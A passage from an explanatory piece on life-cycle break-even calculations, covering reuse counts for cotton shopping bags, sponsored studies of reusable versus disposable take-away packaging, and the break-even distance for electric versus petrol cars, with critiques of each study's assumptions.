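| Assumptions about organic cotton | Reuses, climate change | Reuses, ozone depletion |
|---|---|---|
| As published: two bags and a lower yield | 149 | 20,000 |
| One bag, lower yield | 74 | 10,000 |
| Two bags, same yield as conventional cotton | 114 | 15,000 |
| One bag, same yield | 57 | 7,700 |

The second bag therefore matters more than the yield. Raising the yield penalty from 20% to 40% increases the climate count only from about 137 to 161, whereas dropping the second bag halves it. Without either assumption, organic cotton is close to conventional cotton, and its extra weight accounts for the remaining difference.

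The model may also omit some benefits of organic farming. Bisinella and colleagues describe subtracting the impacts of fertiliser but do not mention subtracting those of pesticides. Organic cotton's ecosystem-toxicity score is about 2.8 times that of conventional cotton, almost the same ratio as for climate change. The toxicity ratio would probably be smaller if the model had included a large benefit from avoiding toxic chemicals.

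### What the sensitivity analysis and the review covered

The study's sensitivity analysis tested three assumptions. The first was that a shopper buys two bags whenever one is too small. Allowing fractional bags, so that the shopper needs about 1.1 organic cotton bags instead of two, cut the climate count from 149 to 83 and the all-indicator count from 20,000 to 10,000. It also cut the all-indicator counts for paper and biopolymer bags from just over 40 to 22.

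For the second test, the researchers assumed that only LDPE bags could serve as bin liners, because cotton, paper and polypropylene let water through. This added about one reuse to the counts for the other bags. For the third, they lowered the production impact of recycled LDPE by 25%, because the database had no figures for the recycled material. This had no effect on cotton.

None of the three tests varied the cotton dataset, which determines both figures. The footnote gives the result without ozone depletion, but it appears below a recommendation to reuse conventional cotton bags "at least 7100 times". The researchers discussed the yield assumption but did not recalculate the number of uses with a different yield.

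Leaving one bag out of the model had a larger effect than two of the three formal tests. After seeing the first draft, stakeholders in the project group pointed out that one retailer sold another conventional cotton bag, which weighed 120 grams and held 31 litres. Bisinella and colleagues did not add it to the model but estimated that including it in the average would lower the climate count by roughly ten. If impact is proportional to weight, that bag alone would need about 26 reuses for climate and 3,700 for ozone depletion. The researchers recommend that retailers who want to sell cotton bags choose light ones with a large volume.

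Two reviewers from COWI, a Danish consultancy, checked the study in January 2018. They asked for more attention to data quality and a clearer statement of critical assumptions, and sections on both were added. They found that the report largely followed ISO 14040 and 14044, but the report states that it does not fully comply because no review panel took part during the project.

The stated reason is that the agency wanted the study for internal decisions, but the published report includes recommendations for shoppers and suggests printing messages such as "reuse me at least 10 times" on bags. A panel that included a cotton producer or a reuse group would have had good reason to question the ozone data.

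### Bin liners, litter and bag capacity

The climate result depends noticeably on household behaviour, specifically whether people reuse plastic bags as bin liners. If the shopper throws the plastic bag straight into the rubbish, its climate impact rises from 72 to 110 grams, and conventional cotton needs about 34 reuses to match it instead of 52. Organic cotton needs just under 100. For ozone depletion, the same change raises the number of reuses for conventional cotton to about 8,300, because the replaced liner has a negative ozone score in this model.

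The study leaves out litter. Bisinella and colleagues considered its effects negligible in Denmark, where the model assumes that the waste system collects every bag. Damgaard, a co-author, has also said that they followed EU guidelines on which indicators to include. This is a reasonable defence of a Danish study, but it doesn't support the same conclusion in a country where many bags reach rivers or the sea. Litter can't be added to the reuse counts either, because none of the 15 indicators measures harm to marine animals. A buyer who cares mainly about marine litter therefore has a reason to prefer cotton that the study did not assess.

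Kometsopha (2019), in *Breaking down the Danish study*, accepted that the figures followed from the method but argued that the method put cotton, especially organic cotton, at a disadvantage. Beyond Plastics, which campaigns against plastic pollution, published the article on its website. The objection is right about the second organic bag. Kometsopha also complained that the study failed to mention the disadvantage, which is too harsh. The study listed the two-bag rule among its critical assumptions, tested it, and stated in the summary that it was decisive for organic cotton, though the recommendations still gave the figure of 20,000.

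The climate figures have held up better than the others. Bisinella and colleagues cite a 2011 study of British supermarket bags by Edwards and Fry, who found that cotton needed around 130 uses to match a high-density polyethylene bag. The Danish counts of 52 and 149, which use a different reference bag, fall on either side of that number. On climate alone, some reusable bags do far better than cotton in the Danish study. A polyester bag needs two reuses and a woven polypropylene bag five, while unbleached paper has a lower impact than LDPE on its first trip.

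### How the press reported the result

Many headlines kept the largest number and left out the indicator behind it. *Organic cotton shopping bags have to be used 20,000 times* (2019), a blog post from April, ended its title with "before they're better for the Earth than plastic disposables". It noted that the study had ignored harm to marine life, but described the best-performing bag as single-use and flimsy, when supermarkets sell the Danish bag for repeated use. In Singapore, Mothership's *Cotton tote bag less environmentally friendly than plastic bag* (2019) called cotton totes "reportedly much more harmful to the environment", although the study assumes Danish waste collection and energy.

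Some reports kept more of the conditions. State of Green's *Plastic bags are more environmentally friendly* gave the figure of 7,100 uses but explained that the plastic bag carries one load of groceries and then household rubbish. *Plastic bags better than their reputation*, from the trade outlet Plastech, included the qualification that LDPE bags have the lowest impacts "when not considering reuse", even though its readers would welcome good news about plastic. Without reuse, the result is unsurprising, because a cotton bag weighs almost ten times as much as an LDPE bag.

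The study's wording made misreading easier. Its summary says to use conventional cotton bags "at least" 7,100 times considering all indicators, while its conclusions use "up to" for the same number. Our World in Data's *Grocery bag comparisons for greenhouse gas emissions* (2018) introduced another error by describing the all-indicator figure as "a combined value", wording that was still on its page in May 2026. This suggests that 14 other indicators contributed to the 7,100, but ozone depletion alone determined it.

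## Disposable and reusable packaging in fast-food restaurants

In November 2022 the European Commission proposed a Packaging and Packaging Waste Regulation that would have required take-away businesses to sell a rising share of their products in reusable packaging. The share for drinks was 20% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, and for ready-made meals 10% and 40%. The regulation would also have banned single-use packaging for customers who eat in. While the EU institutions negotiated the text, paper-packaging makers, McDonald's and a company with an interest in reuse all paid for studies of whether reusable packaging would be better for the environment. The studies contradict each other, mostly because they make different assumptions about what customers do with a container after the meal.

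### Who paid for the studies and what they found

The European Paper Packaging Alliance, whose members include Huhtamaki, Stora Enso and Seda, commissioned two studies from the consultancy Ramboll. Ramboll finished the first, on eating in, at the end of 2020. Its functional unit was a year of food and drink consumed in an average European fast-food restaurant. Ramboll assumed that each reusable item would be reused 100 times, an average of figures in the literature, and the result favoured paper.

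The second study, *Comparative Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) Single-Use and Multiple-Use Tableware Systems* (Castellani and Cardamone, 2022), compared two packaging systems over a year of take-away service from the same kind of restaurant. One system used paper cups, boxes and wraps, and the other used polypropylene items that customers bring back. The disposable system caused 20.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per restaurant and the reusable system 39.8 tonnes. The disposable system also had the lower impact in the other 11 categories. The report gives the difference in emissions as 48% because it divides by the reusable system's total. Relative to the disposable system, the reusable system emitted 91% more.

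McDonald's sponsored *No silver bullet*, a study by the management consultancy Kearney that also argued against relying on reuse. In *Unveiling the Complexities*, a critique of the Kearney and Ramboll take-away studies, Hann (2023) notes that Kearney's text does not mention the sponsor. Hann works for the environmental consultancy Eunomia. His paper is on the website of Reloop, which campaigns for reuse and deposit schemes, and he thanks Environmental Action Germany, another campaign group, for its input.

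Two months later Eunomia published *Assessing Climate Impact* (Bradbury, Kirk-Smith and colleagues, 2023). *Assessing Climate Impact* modelled six kinds of take-away container for TOMRA, a Norwegian company that makes bottle-return machines and has since run a reusable-cup scheme in the Danish city of Aarhus. It used one serving of food or drink as the functional unit and assessed only climate change. Reusable cups cut emissions by at least 70% and reusable bowls by 55% compared with paper. Pizza boxes were the only format for which the disposable version had lower emissions.

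The baseline scenarios of the two take-away studies have little in common.

| Assumption | Ramboll's study for the paper alliance | Eunomia's study for TOMRA |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 50% | 98% |
| Special trips to return containers | Half of customers, over 1 km or 3 km | 3% of containers, by car over 2 km |
| Cars | All built to the Euro 4 emission standard | Half electric, half combustion |
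| Professional washing | Dishwasher in the restaurant | Large central plant, served by electric vans |
| Washing at home | Half of returned items, except from drive-throughs | Mostly a cold rinse, with a dishwasher for greasy boxes and bowls |
| Recycling of disposable paper | 30% | 10% |

### How return rates determine the number of uses

A restaurant chain that owns its containers cannot decide how often each one gets used, because that depends on customers. If a share r of containers comes back each time, every container has a first use, a share r of them have a second, r² have a third, and so on. The average number of uses is

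1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

| Return rate | Average uses per container | Share of a container's production impact carried by each serving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 30% |
| 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 95% | 20 | 5% |
| 98% | 50 | 2% |

The cup in the earlier example, which breaks even at 20 uses, therefore needs a return rate of 95%. Small differences in the return rate matter most when it is already high. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds an average of 30 uses per cup, while raising it from 50% to 70% adds little more than one. Hann makes the same point but overstates it when he writes that raising the rate from 70% to 90% reduces the impact of raw materials by 300%; the correct figure is two-thirds.

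The formula assumes that containers never wear out. If a box wears out after 50 uses, a 98% return rate gives an average of about 32 uses, because customers lose many boxes before the 50th use.

Hann applies the formula to the take-away study's return rates of 50% and 70%. The 70% rate comes from the study's sensitivity analysis and is also the rate Kearney assumes. He concludes that containers would be used only two or three times, which is "not a viable system to aim for". He is right about such a scheme, since even in Eunomia's model every reusable format performs worse than disposables at those rates.

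It is less certain that Ramboll's model works this way. Castellani and Cardamone state a return rate of 50% and an average of 50 reuses, which cannot both be true if the return rate is the share of items that come back after each use. Their results fit the higher number of uses better. A set with one of each replaced item weighs 51 grams in paper and wood and 292 grams in polypropylene. If a 50% return rate meant two uses per item, the plastic set would need 146 grams of material per use, almost three times as much as the disposables, and production would be a large part of the impact. Yet the study finds that producing the plastic items plays a limited role in most categories. Doubling the number of reuses to 100 also had a small effect, whereas under the formula it would have had none, because practically no container with a 50% chance of coming back would reach its fiftieth use.

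The main problem with the study's reuse system is therefore probably the cost of each return. Let P again be the impact of making and disposing of a container, and let t be the impact of bringing one back and washing it. An average serving needs 1 − r new containers and r returned ones, so its impact is

(1 − r)P + rt = P − r(P − t).

A higher return rate helps only if t is smaller than P. When Castellani and Cardamone raised the rate from 50% to 70%, reuse fell further behind disposable packaging, because the extra transport and washing outweighed the savings in production. By this formula, returning a container must have done more harm than making a new one, so the model implies that customers should throw the plastic box away after a single meal. Hann comments that such a result points to fundamental problems in the system being modelled, and no sensible operator would run a scheme that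 way.

### The trip back to the restaurant

Transport causes most of the reusable system's climate impact in the take-away study. Castellani and Cardamone assumed that drive-through customers eat nearby and drive 1 kilometre to return their containers. Other customers live or work 3 kilometres away on average, and travel in equal shares by car, scooter, bicycle, public transport and on foot. The study counts only half of these journeys, on the grounds that the rest would have happened anyway, for example to buy another meal.

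The study acknowledges that research on how people behave in return schemes is scarce, and that the purpose of the trip might determine which option performs better. When its sensitivity analysis lowered the share of special trips from 50% to 20%, reuse came close to paper on climate and moved ahead in four of the 12 categories: ozone depletion, ionising radiation and two forms of eutrophication. The conclusions report these ranking reversals, but the executive summary discusses only categories in which paper kept its lead.

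Hann continued the calculation and put the climate break-even point at 18% of returns being special trips, only two percentage points below the lowest value that Ramboll tested. He calls his figures illustrative because he did not have the underlying data. He also claims that reuse would have half the climate impact of disposables if fewer than 6% of returns were special trips, but this doesn't fit his break-even point. If emissions rise in proportion to the number of these trips, a straight line through the study's baseline and Hann's break-even point gives a saving of about a third at 6%, and a saving of half only when there are almost no special trips.

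The break-even point is still informative because readers can compare it with their own estimate of how many customers would make a special journey to return a burger box. Under Ramboll's other assumptions, an estimate of one in four favours paper, and one in ten favours reuse. Hann considers even 20% implausible for a business built on convenience. A University of Michigan study by Hitt and colleagues, which he recommends as a better model, assumed in its base case that customers return containers only when they pick up more food.

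### The charge that the baseline was stacked

A baseline is stacked when several uncertain assumptions all favour the same option. Each may be defensible alone, but together they describe an unusually good or bad case, which the study then treats as normal. Hann accuses the take-away study of stacking its baseline by assuming low return rates, decentralised washing and too many return trips.

As evidence, he combined the four changes in Ramboll's sensitivity analysis that had each lowered the impact of reuse. From the study's list, these appear to be 100 reuses, fewer special trips, no washing at home and washing at an outside plant. No single change was enough for reuse to beat paper on climate, but together they gave reuse about half the climate impact of disposables. Castellani and Cardamone had changed one assumption at a time, which they said kept the results transparent and traceable,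 so their tests could not show the combined effect.

Hann also objects to how the study models home washing. It averages four habits: washing by hand in hot water, using a dishwasher, wiping with paper towels and rinsing in cold water. The average wash uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours of energy, 0.8 litres of water and 2.9 grams of paper towel, about the weight of the disposable wooden spoon. Hann thinks a cold rinse is enough and that a study should model the behaviour a scheme would encourage. That makes sense for designing a scheme, but an average that includes people who wash too thoroughly may be more realistic for predicting its effects.

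Another complaint is that the study combines nine kinds of item into a single result. A drinks cup is light and stacks well, while a burger box is bulky and greasy, so reuse might suit only one of them. The Commission had proposed different targets for drinks and food, and a total for the whole restaurant could not show whether either target made sense.

Hann's last major criticism of the take-away study concerns its data. The return rate and the number of reuses come from confidential questionnaires completed by restaurant operators, and the split between drive-through, delivery and other sales is also confidential, so readers cannot check the figures that matter most. Hann calls the trial data "confidential and unverified", which goes too far, because the review panel had access to the confidential primary data in the models under a non-disclosure agreement. The panel could check how Ramboll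 used the data, but it could not ensure that restaurant chains with a commercial interest in disposables had given representative answers.

He is harsher about Kearney's study, which was not peer reviewed and disclosed so few assumptions that he found it almost impossible to work out how the analysis was done. It gave no basis for its figures on washing. It also stacked the baseline in a different way, by assuming large future improvements in recycling, from a current rate of 13% for paper, but none in the design of reuse schemes.

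Whether a reusable cup reduces plastic waste depends partly on its return rate. According to Hann, Kearney claims that a reusable Starbucks cup with its lid can contain nine times as much plastic as a disposable plastic-lined paper cup with its lid. At Kearney's return rate of 70%, that reusable cup would produce 2.7 times as much plastic waste per drink as the disposable one, but at 90% it would produce 10% less. Kearney also cites estimates that a reusable cup needs 50 to 100 uses to reduce plastic waste, which Hann finds inconsistent with the ninefold figure. The two claims might refer to different cups, but a reader of the study could not easily find out.

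Life-cycle researchers outside the two consultancies raised similar concerns. In 2023 a group of them sent EU policymakers the open letter that called comparisons without scenario analyses and break-even points inaccurate. In a letter to a life-cycle journal in March 2024, Cottafava and colleagues graded four studies (the two by Ramboll, one by Kearney and one by Eunomia) against 11 criteria. Some of the criteria repeat the ISO standards, such as a clear goal and scope and coverage of the whole life cycle. Those that go beyond the standards include authors with no conflict of interest, as many relevant impact categories as possible, scenarios for different business models, and break-even points.

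All four studies fell short on some of the criteria, including the one that supported reuse. The independence requirement is especially demanding, since companies or trade associations with a stake in the result paid for all four. Cottafava and colleagues point out that no international standard explains how to compare a reusable product with a disposable one. Ramboll could therefore meet the ISO requirements without publishing a break-even point.

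### The paper alliance's defence

The take-away report anticipates several of these objections. It acknowledges that many earlier studies found an advantage for reuse after enough uses, and gives three reasons to trust its own result more: it used primary data, compared whole systems, and ran an extensive sensitivity analysis.

The primary data are a strength. Paper mills and packaging factories in countries such as Finland, Austria, Germany and France supplied recent figures on their own production, while earlier studies mostly relied on general databases. But these data cover only the disposable system. For the reusable system, Castellani and Cardamone relied on literature, assumptions and what restaurant operators told them, because no take-away scheme of this size existed.

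They say that better paper data largely explain why their results differ from earlier ones, but their own model suggests that the assumed share of special trips could explain the difference. If Hann's break-even point is roughly right, lowering that share from 50% to 18% closes the entire climate gap without any change to the paper data. Closing the gap by changing only paper's emissions would require them to be almost twice as high as the mills' data imply.

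There is also some reason to compare whole systems. A restaurant that switches to reusables needs dishwashers, storage and staff time as well as new cups, and it would still use some disposable items. The study includes the same paper delivery bags, fries bags and cup holders in both systems, which a comparison of one cup with another would miss. A whole-system result is useful to a chain deciding whether to replace everything. It is less useful to a legislator who could require reusable cups but not reusable burger boxes. Ramboll could also have published results for each item using the same method.

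The report lists nine sensitivity tests. Five change the reusable system in ways meant to help it, which suggests that Ramboll was not only looking for confirmation. But the other four concern recycling, incineration and landfill, which the earlier eat-in study had already found to have minor effects. Ramboll did not test newer cars or a share of special trips below 20%, and it did not look for a break-even point. All cars are assumed to meet only Euro 4, a standard from the mid-2000s. The report calls this "conservative", but it increases the impact of reuse.

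Some of the baseline's assumptions favour reuse. The study assumes that only 30% of disposable paper packaging is recycled, although the official European rate for all paper and cardboard packaging is 82.9%. Using official rates for both materials widened paper's lead. The study also assumes that paper mills use ordinary grid electricity, even where they claim to buy only renewable power. The assumptions that count against reuse are mostly about transport, where they affect the result most.

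A three-person panel reviewed the study as it progressed and found that it conformed to the ISO standards. The panel called the conclusions "a sound and fair reflection" of the two systems' potential impacts, but said it would have liked results for toxicity and land use. Ramboll had left these out because the mills' data did not support them. Land use matters because one system depends on forestry, and Hann argues that replacing plastic with paper increases the demand for wood. One reviewer, Umberto Arena, had co-written a 2021 paper with Cardamone that supplied the study's data on recycling polypropylene. This does not breach the ISO definition of an independent expert, though a critic could fairly ask for a reviewer less connected to the study's sources.

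In its report, Ramboll describes the comparison as valid only for the specific assumptions used, and tells the alliance not to present partial extracts as what a "Ramboll study says". Hann complains that marketing material nevertheless presented the baseline as fact.

### Whether Eunomia's baseline is stacked too

Bradbury and colleagues chose almost every uncertain value in favour of reuse. Their baseline assumes that customers return 98% of containers and rarely make a special trip to do so, that electric vans collect the containers, and that a modern central plant washes them with electricity from a 2030 grid. They describe this as a plausible picture of a mature scheme. It is also close to the best a scheme could achieve, so Hann's criticism of Ramboll also applies to his own firm's study.

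There is little evidence for these values. For the return rate, the study cites Kooky2Go, a Swiss scheme that charges a deposit of one franc per cup, and other schemes whose data are confidential. A deposit scheme for cups is weak evidence of whether people will return greasy pizza boxes. For special trips, the study extrapolates from bottle deposits and describes the evidence as poor.

The model uses a cleaner grid for washing and for transport to and from the washing plant, but not for making the packaging. Since most emissions from disposables come from production, this probably favours reuse. Bradbury and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and justify it partly by saying that cleaner electricity would affect both systems similarly, but that is a reason to include it in both.

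The washing figures, however, are much less favourable to reusable burger boxes in the study for the reuse company than in Ramboll's study for the paper industry. The reuse company study's central plant uses 69 kilowatt-hours an hour and can wash 4,950 cold-drink cups in that time but only 750 burger boxes, which is 0.014 kilowatt-hours per cup and 0.092 per burger box. Ramboll assumed an average of 0.017 kilowatt-hours for any item washed in a restaurant.

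Unlike Ramboll, Bradbury and colleagues published the break-even points that allow a reader to replace their optimistic assumptions.

| Reusable container | Emissions saved compared with paper in the baseline | Uses to break even | Return rate to break even | Share of special car trips at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-drink cup | At least 70% | 6 | 83% | 45% |
| Hot-drink cup | At least 70% | 6 | 83% | 45% |
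| Bowl | 55% | 13 | 92% | 27% |
| Sushi box | 20% | 35 | 97% | 20% |
| Burger box | 13% | 30 | 97% | 9% |
| Pizza box | None | 63 | 98% | Already worse with no special trips |

The table supports a firm conclusion about cups and a weak one about burger boxes. Reusable cups would still have lower emissions than disposable ones if the return rate fell from 98% to 85%, or if one container in three came back on a special trip. Reusable burger boxes lose their advantage if the return rate drops by little more than a percentage point, if special trips rise from 3% to just over 9%, or if the washing plant runs below about three-quarters of its maximum throughput. If 20% of containers came back on special trips, the lowest share in Ramboll's analysis, reusable cups and bowls would still have lower emissions than disposable ones, sushi boxes would have equal emissions, and burger boxes would have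 higher emissions.

These points also come from changing one assumption at a time. The 83% return rate for cups is enough only if special trips stay rare and the electricity is clean. The study does not show what happens if a scheme falls short on several of these conditions at once. That might well happen, because a large deposit could raise the return rate but also lead more people to drive back with a single cup.

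Bradbury and colleagues suggest that manufacturers treat the number of uses needed to break even as the minimum design life. A burger box designed for only that minimum, 30 uses, would not break even on average. At a 97% return rate, the average box would be used about 20 times, because customers would keep or lose many of them early. Even at 98%, the box would have to withstand about 46 uses to average 30.

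The study also covers only one impact category, while Ramboll's covers 12. Its credited technical reviewer is Hann, who had criticised Ramboll's assumptions two months earlier and was checking his own colleagues' work. Some of the compared containers also differ in size. The reusable hot-drink cup holds 300 millilitres and the paper one 395, which favours reuse, but the reusable bowl is larger than its paper equivalent.

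Hann defends optimistic assumptions by arguing that analysts should ask whether reuse can work, instead of judging it by poorly designed schemes. This is a reasonable question to ask about a law that would take effect in 2030, and Ramboll and Eunomia both studied hypothetical systems. But a study of what reuse could achieve cannot show what a legal requirement would achieve, because restaurants would have to comply whether or not their customers returned 98% of the boxes.

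### The Nordic study and the final regulation

A Nordic study published in 2024 found that reusable packaging breaks even after six uses in most impact categories and after eight to 14 in the others. By the return-rate formula, a scheme would need to get back 83% of its containers to reach six uses and about 93% to reach 14. The 83% matches Eunomia's figure for cups. Both rates are higher than the 50% and 70% in the paper alliance's study and lower than the 98% in TOMRA's.

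The studies therefore conflict less than the headlines suggested. A take-away scheme that loses a third of its containers at each use will probably do more harm than paper packaging. One that recovers more than nine in ten, with few special trips to return them, will probably do less harm for light items such as cups. The studies cannot show which kind of scheme a legal target would produce, because that depends on deposits, collection points and whether restaurant chains share containers.

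The EU adopted the law, Regulation 2025/40, at the end of 2024 without the binding reuse targets for take-away. It requires take-away businesses to let customers bring their own containers from February 2027, and to offer a reusable option from February 2028 at no higher price than the disposable one. From 2030 these businesses must "endeavour" to offer 10% of their products in reusable packaging. The smallest firms are exempt from the duty to offer reusables. The ban on single-use packaging for customers who eat in, which also starts in 2030, now covers only plastic.

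## Electric and petrol cars: the distance at which emissions break even

Producing an electric car usually causes more greenhouse gas emissions than producing a petrol car, mainly because of the battery, but driving it causes fewer emissions per kilometre. The break-even distance is the extra emissions from production divided by the saving per kilometre, which is the formula for reusable cups with kilometres in place of uses. In November 2020, several British newspapers reported that an electric car had to travel almost 50,000 miles to break even. Within days, a critic recalculated the distance for the same two cars and got about a third of that figure.

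### How battery emissions affect the distance

Analysts state the emissions from making a battery in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity. Suppose an electric car has a 60 kWh battery, building the rest of it emits as much as building a petrol car, and driving it emits 100 grams less per kilometre. If making the battery emits 175 kilograms per kWh, it adds 10,500 kilograms and the car breaks even after 105,000 kilometres. At 75 kilograms per kWh, it adds 4,500 kilograms and the car breaks even after 45,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year would need almost nine years to break even in the first case and less than four in the second.

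The emissions an electric car saves per kilometre depend on how its electricity is generated. In the table below, the petrol car causes 200 grams of emissions per kilometre, including those from producing its fuel, and the electric car uses 0.2 kWh per kilometre.

| Emissions from electricity, grams per kWh | Saving, grams per km | Break-even with a battery at 75 kg per kWh | Break-even with a battery at 175 kg per kWh |
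|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 30,000 km | 70,000 km |
| 500 | 100 | 45,000 km | 105,000 km |
| 750 | 50 | 90,000 km | 210,000 km |
| 1,000 | 0 | never | never |

An electric car never breaks even if its electricity causes high enough emissions, just as a reusable cup never does if washing it causes high enough emissions. The car's lifetime distance does not change the break-even point, only whether the car reaches it. If electricity causes 750 grams of emissions per kWh and making the battery causes 175 kilograms per kWh of capacity, an electric car scrapped after 150,000 kilometres has caused more emissions than the petrol car over the same distance, while one scrapped after 240,000 kilometres has caused less.

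### The Swedish battery estimates of 2017 and 2019

Much of the argument about electric cars in the late 2010s relied on a number from IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute. In *The Life Cycle Energy Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Lithium-Ion Batteries*, Romare and Dahllöf (2017) estimated that making a car battery emitted 150 to 200 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per kWh of capacity. Their report, funded by two Swedish government agencies, reviewed earlier studies and made no new measurements. They used only a few studies in the final review because the others were not transparent enough. They also warned that the data came from a time when factories made few electric cars, and that it did not include the effects of larger-scale production.

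Zemo's *New report* (2017), a summary on the website of a British low-emission transport partnership, applied the estimate to a 100 kWh battery, which would cause 15 to 20 tonnes of emissions before the car was driven. The summary noted that the calculation assumed electricity from 50% to 70% fossil sources. *Effects of battery manufacturing on electric vehicle lifecycle emissions*, a briefing from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, lists two much lower estimates from 2017, one of 56 kilograms per kWh and one of 96 to 127.

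IVL objected to some of the press coverage, writing in *IVL comments to reactions in media on battery study* that "the study is not comparative" and that comparisons with petrol cars were only examples to convey the size of the emissions. The objection is fair, because an estimate of battery emissions does not give the saving per kilometre. But a reader who already has a figure for that saving needs only the battery estimate to work out a break-even distance, so journalists were bound to use it that way.

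Two years later, in *Lithium-Ion Vehicle Battery Production*, Emilsson and Dahllöf (2019) lowered IVL's estimate to 61 to 106 kilograms per kWh for the most common type of battery, or up to 146 if they included less transparent data. In the example above, with a 60 kWh battery and a saving of 100 grams per kilometre, the break-even distance is 90,000 to 120,000 kilometres with the 2017 range and roughly 37,000 to 64,000 with the main 2019 range.

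The top of the range fell mainly because of better data on factories. Cell production needs very dry air, and the commercial plants that researchers had now visited used less energy per battery because they ran close to full capacity. Earlier calculations had also assumed that manufacturers coat both electrodes using a flammable solvent, which takes a lot of heated air to evaporate safely, but factories commonly use water for one of them. Emilsson and Dahllöf put the energy for making cells at 216 megajoules per kWh of capacity, compared with 350 to 650 in the earlier report.

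The bottom of the range fell mainly because the revised estimate included factories that run almost entirely on fossil-free electricity, which the researchers said were not yet common. The revision also left out recycling, which had contributed about 15 kilograms per kWh to the earlier estimate. Adding it back would give a range of 76 to 121 kilograms per kWh. Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, presented the revision as a two- to threefold improvement in two years, but some of the drop came from the change of scope and some from correcting old assumptions.

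The new range is a sensitivity analysis of one input, the factory's electricity. Materials account for 59 kilograms per kWh, and the factory adds between 2 and 47 depending on its electricity source. The high figure assumes that the factory runs on mostly fossil electricity and also uses it for heating. If the factory burns natural gas for heat instead, the total is 70 to 77 regardless of the electricity source.

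A later estimate, 72.8 kilograms per kWh for batteries in cars sold in the EU, falls inside that narrower range. Negri and Bieker (2025) calculated it in the ICCT report *Life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions from passenger cars in the European Union*, assuming that 56% of the cells came from China, where production emits about 80 kilograms per kWh, and 30% from Europe, where it emits about 60.

### The 2020 report backed by carmakers

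*Decarbonising Road Transport* appeared shortly after the British government announced that it would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2030. The companies listed on the report included Aston Martin, Honda, McLaren and the parts maker Bosch. The report compared the Polestar 2, an electric car, with a petrol Volvo XC40. Evison (2020) writes in *Report reveals carbon issues with EVs and ICE* that the report put production emissions at 24 tonnes for the Polestar and 14 tonnes for the Volvo, and the break-even distance at 48,700 miles (about 78,000 kilometres).

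The sponsors had a commercial interest in the answer. Aston Martin had paused work on its first electric car that January, and McLaren did not plan to sell one until the second half of the decade. The report favoured synthetic fuels, which would let carmakers keep selling combustion engines.

The report's last page listed a public relations firm, Clarendon Communications, as the contact. The Next Web reported that the firm had existed only since February 2020. Michael Liebreich, a clean-energy adviser, looked up its address in the Land Registry. Electrek's *Did Aston Martin publish fake emission numbers about EVs?* recounts that the address was a house owned by the firm's only director and her husband, Aston Martin's director of government and external affairs. Liebreich called the firm a "sock puppet". Its website had listed Aston Martin and Bosch as clients, but the list was later removed.

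The firm's ownership does not affect whether the number was right, though the newspapers should have known who was behind the report. electrive's *UK newspapers print false “study” from PR firm* (2020) said the report contained false figures, but Polestar, which makes electric cars, had itself published the disputed distance for the average European electricity mix. Autocar's *Polestar lifts the lid on lifetime EV emissions* gives Polestar's other result, 31,000 miles with wind power. According to Autocar, the report had also praised Polestar and Volkswagen for publishing such figures.

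Polestar's figures also show that the electric car had lower emissions overall. Over 125,000 miles (about 200,000 kilometres), Polestar attributes 41 tonnes of emissions to the petrol car's fuel and 55 tonnes to the car in total, including production. The break-even distance implies that the electric car's electricity caused about 15 tonnes, for a total of 39, almost 30% less. A headline that gives only the break-even distance of 48,700 miles omits that the electric car's total emissions are lower for the remaining 76,000 miles.

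### What the recalculation changed

Auke Hoekstra, an electric-vehicle researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology whom Autocar describes as an advocate for electric vehicles, recalculated the break-even distance. InsideEVs reported his results as 25,000 kilometres with renewable electricity, 27,000 with the EU mix and 30,000 with the global mix. Bloomberg News' *Aston Martin-Backed Report Overstates Electric Car Climate Harm* (2020) compared his figure of 16,000 miles with the report's 48,000. According to InsideEVs, the 16,000-mile figure assumes renewable electricity, and the one comparable to the report's is almost 17,000.

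Liebreich summarised the main errors that Hoekstra found:

- The report took the petrol car's fuel consumption from the official laboratory test, which understates what drivers use.
- It omitted emissions from producing petrol.
- It assumed that British electricity would not become cleaner during the car's life.
- There appeared to be anomalies in the emissions from making the rest of the car, apart from the drivetrain.

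Battery emissions, the subject of the dispute over IVL's estimates, are not on the list.

Hoekstra's totals do not separate the effects of these corrections, but we can estimate each effect roughly from Polestar's published figures. Producing the electric car emits 10 tonnes more than producing the petrol car. The petrol car's fuel then causes about 204 grams of emissions per kilometre, and the electric car's electricity about 76. For real-world consumption, the table uses Negri and Bieker's finding that cars consume more in actual driving than in European tests, by 20% for petrol cars and about 25% for electric ones.

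| Change to Polestar's figures | Break-even distance |
|---|---|
| None | 78,000 km |
| Petrol car uses 20% more fuel | 59,000 km |
| Petrol car uses 20% more fuel, electric car 25% more electricity | 67,000 km |
| Electricity causes no emissions | 49,000 km |
| Production gap is 6 tonnes instead of 10 | 47,000 km |
| 20% more fuel and emission-free electricity | 41,000 km |
| 20% more fuel, emission-free electricity and a 6-tonne gap | 25,000 km |

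The test-cycle objection is sound. Correcting for it shortens the break-even distance by about a quarter if the analyst corrects only the petrol car, but by a seventh if the analyst corrects both cars.

The objection about fuel production does not fit Polestar's figures, which probably include it already, so adding it would count it twice. The Volvo's official rating was 163 grams per kilometre, and Polestar used a figure 25% higher. In Negri and Bieker's data, producing fossil petrol adds about 27% to the emissions from burning it. Counting fuel production matters a great deal, because the break-even distance would have been about 115,000 kilometres if the petrol car had caused only the rated 163 grams.

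Hoekstra also said that the report underestimated emissions from combustion cars by roughly half. That seems too high for this pair of cars, since adding 20% for real driving raises Polestar's figure only from 204 to about 245 grams per kilometre. With a petrol car at 245 grams and clean electricity, his break-even distance of 25,000 kilometres would require a production gap of about 6 tonnes. Much of his reduction in the distance must therefore come from the production of the cars, or from a petrol figure well above 245 grams. Liebreich was most tentative about the production correction.

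The original break-even distance was still too long. Using real-world consumption alone brings it below 70,000 kilometres. A cleaner grid shortens it only a little further, because most drivers cover that distance in the car's first few years. Whether it is as low as 27,000 kilometres depends on which production figures are accepted for one electric model and one petrol model.

### The sponsors' reply

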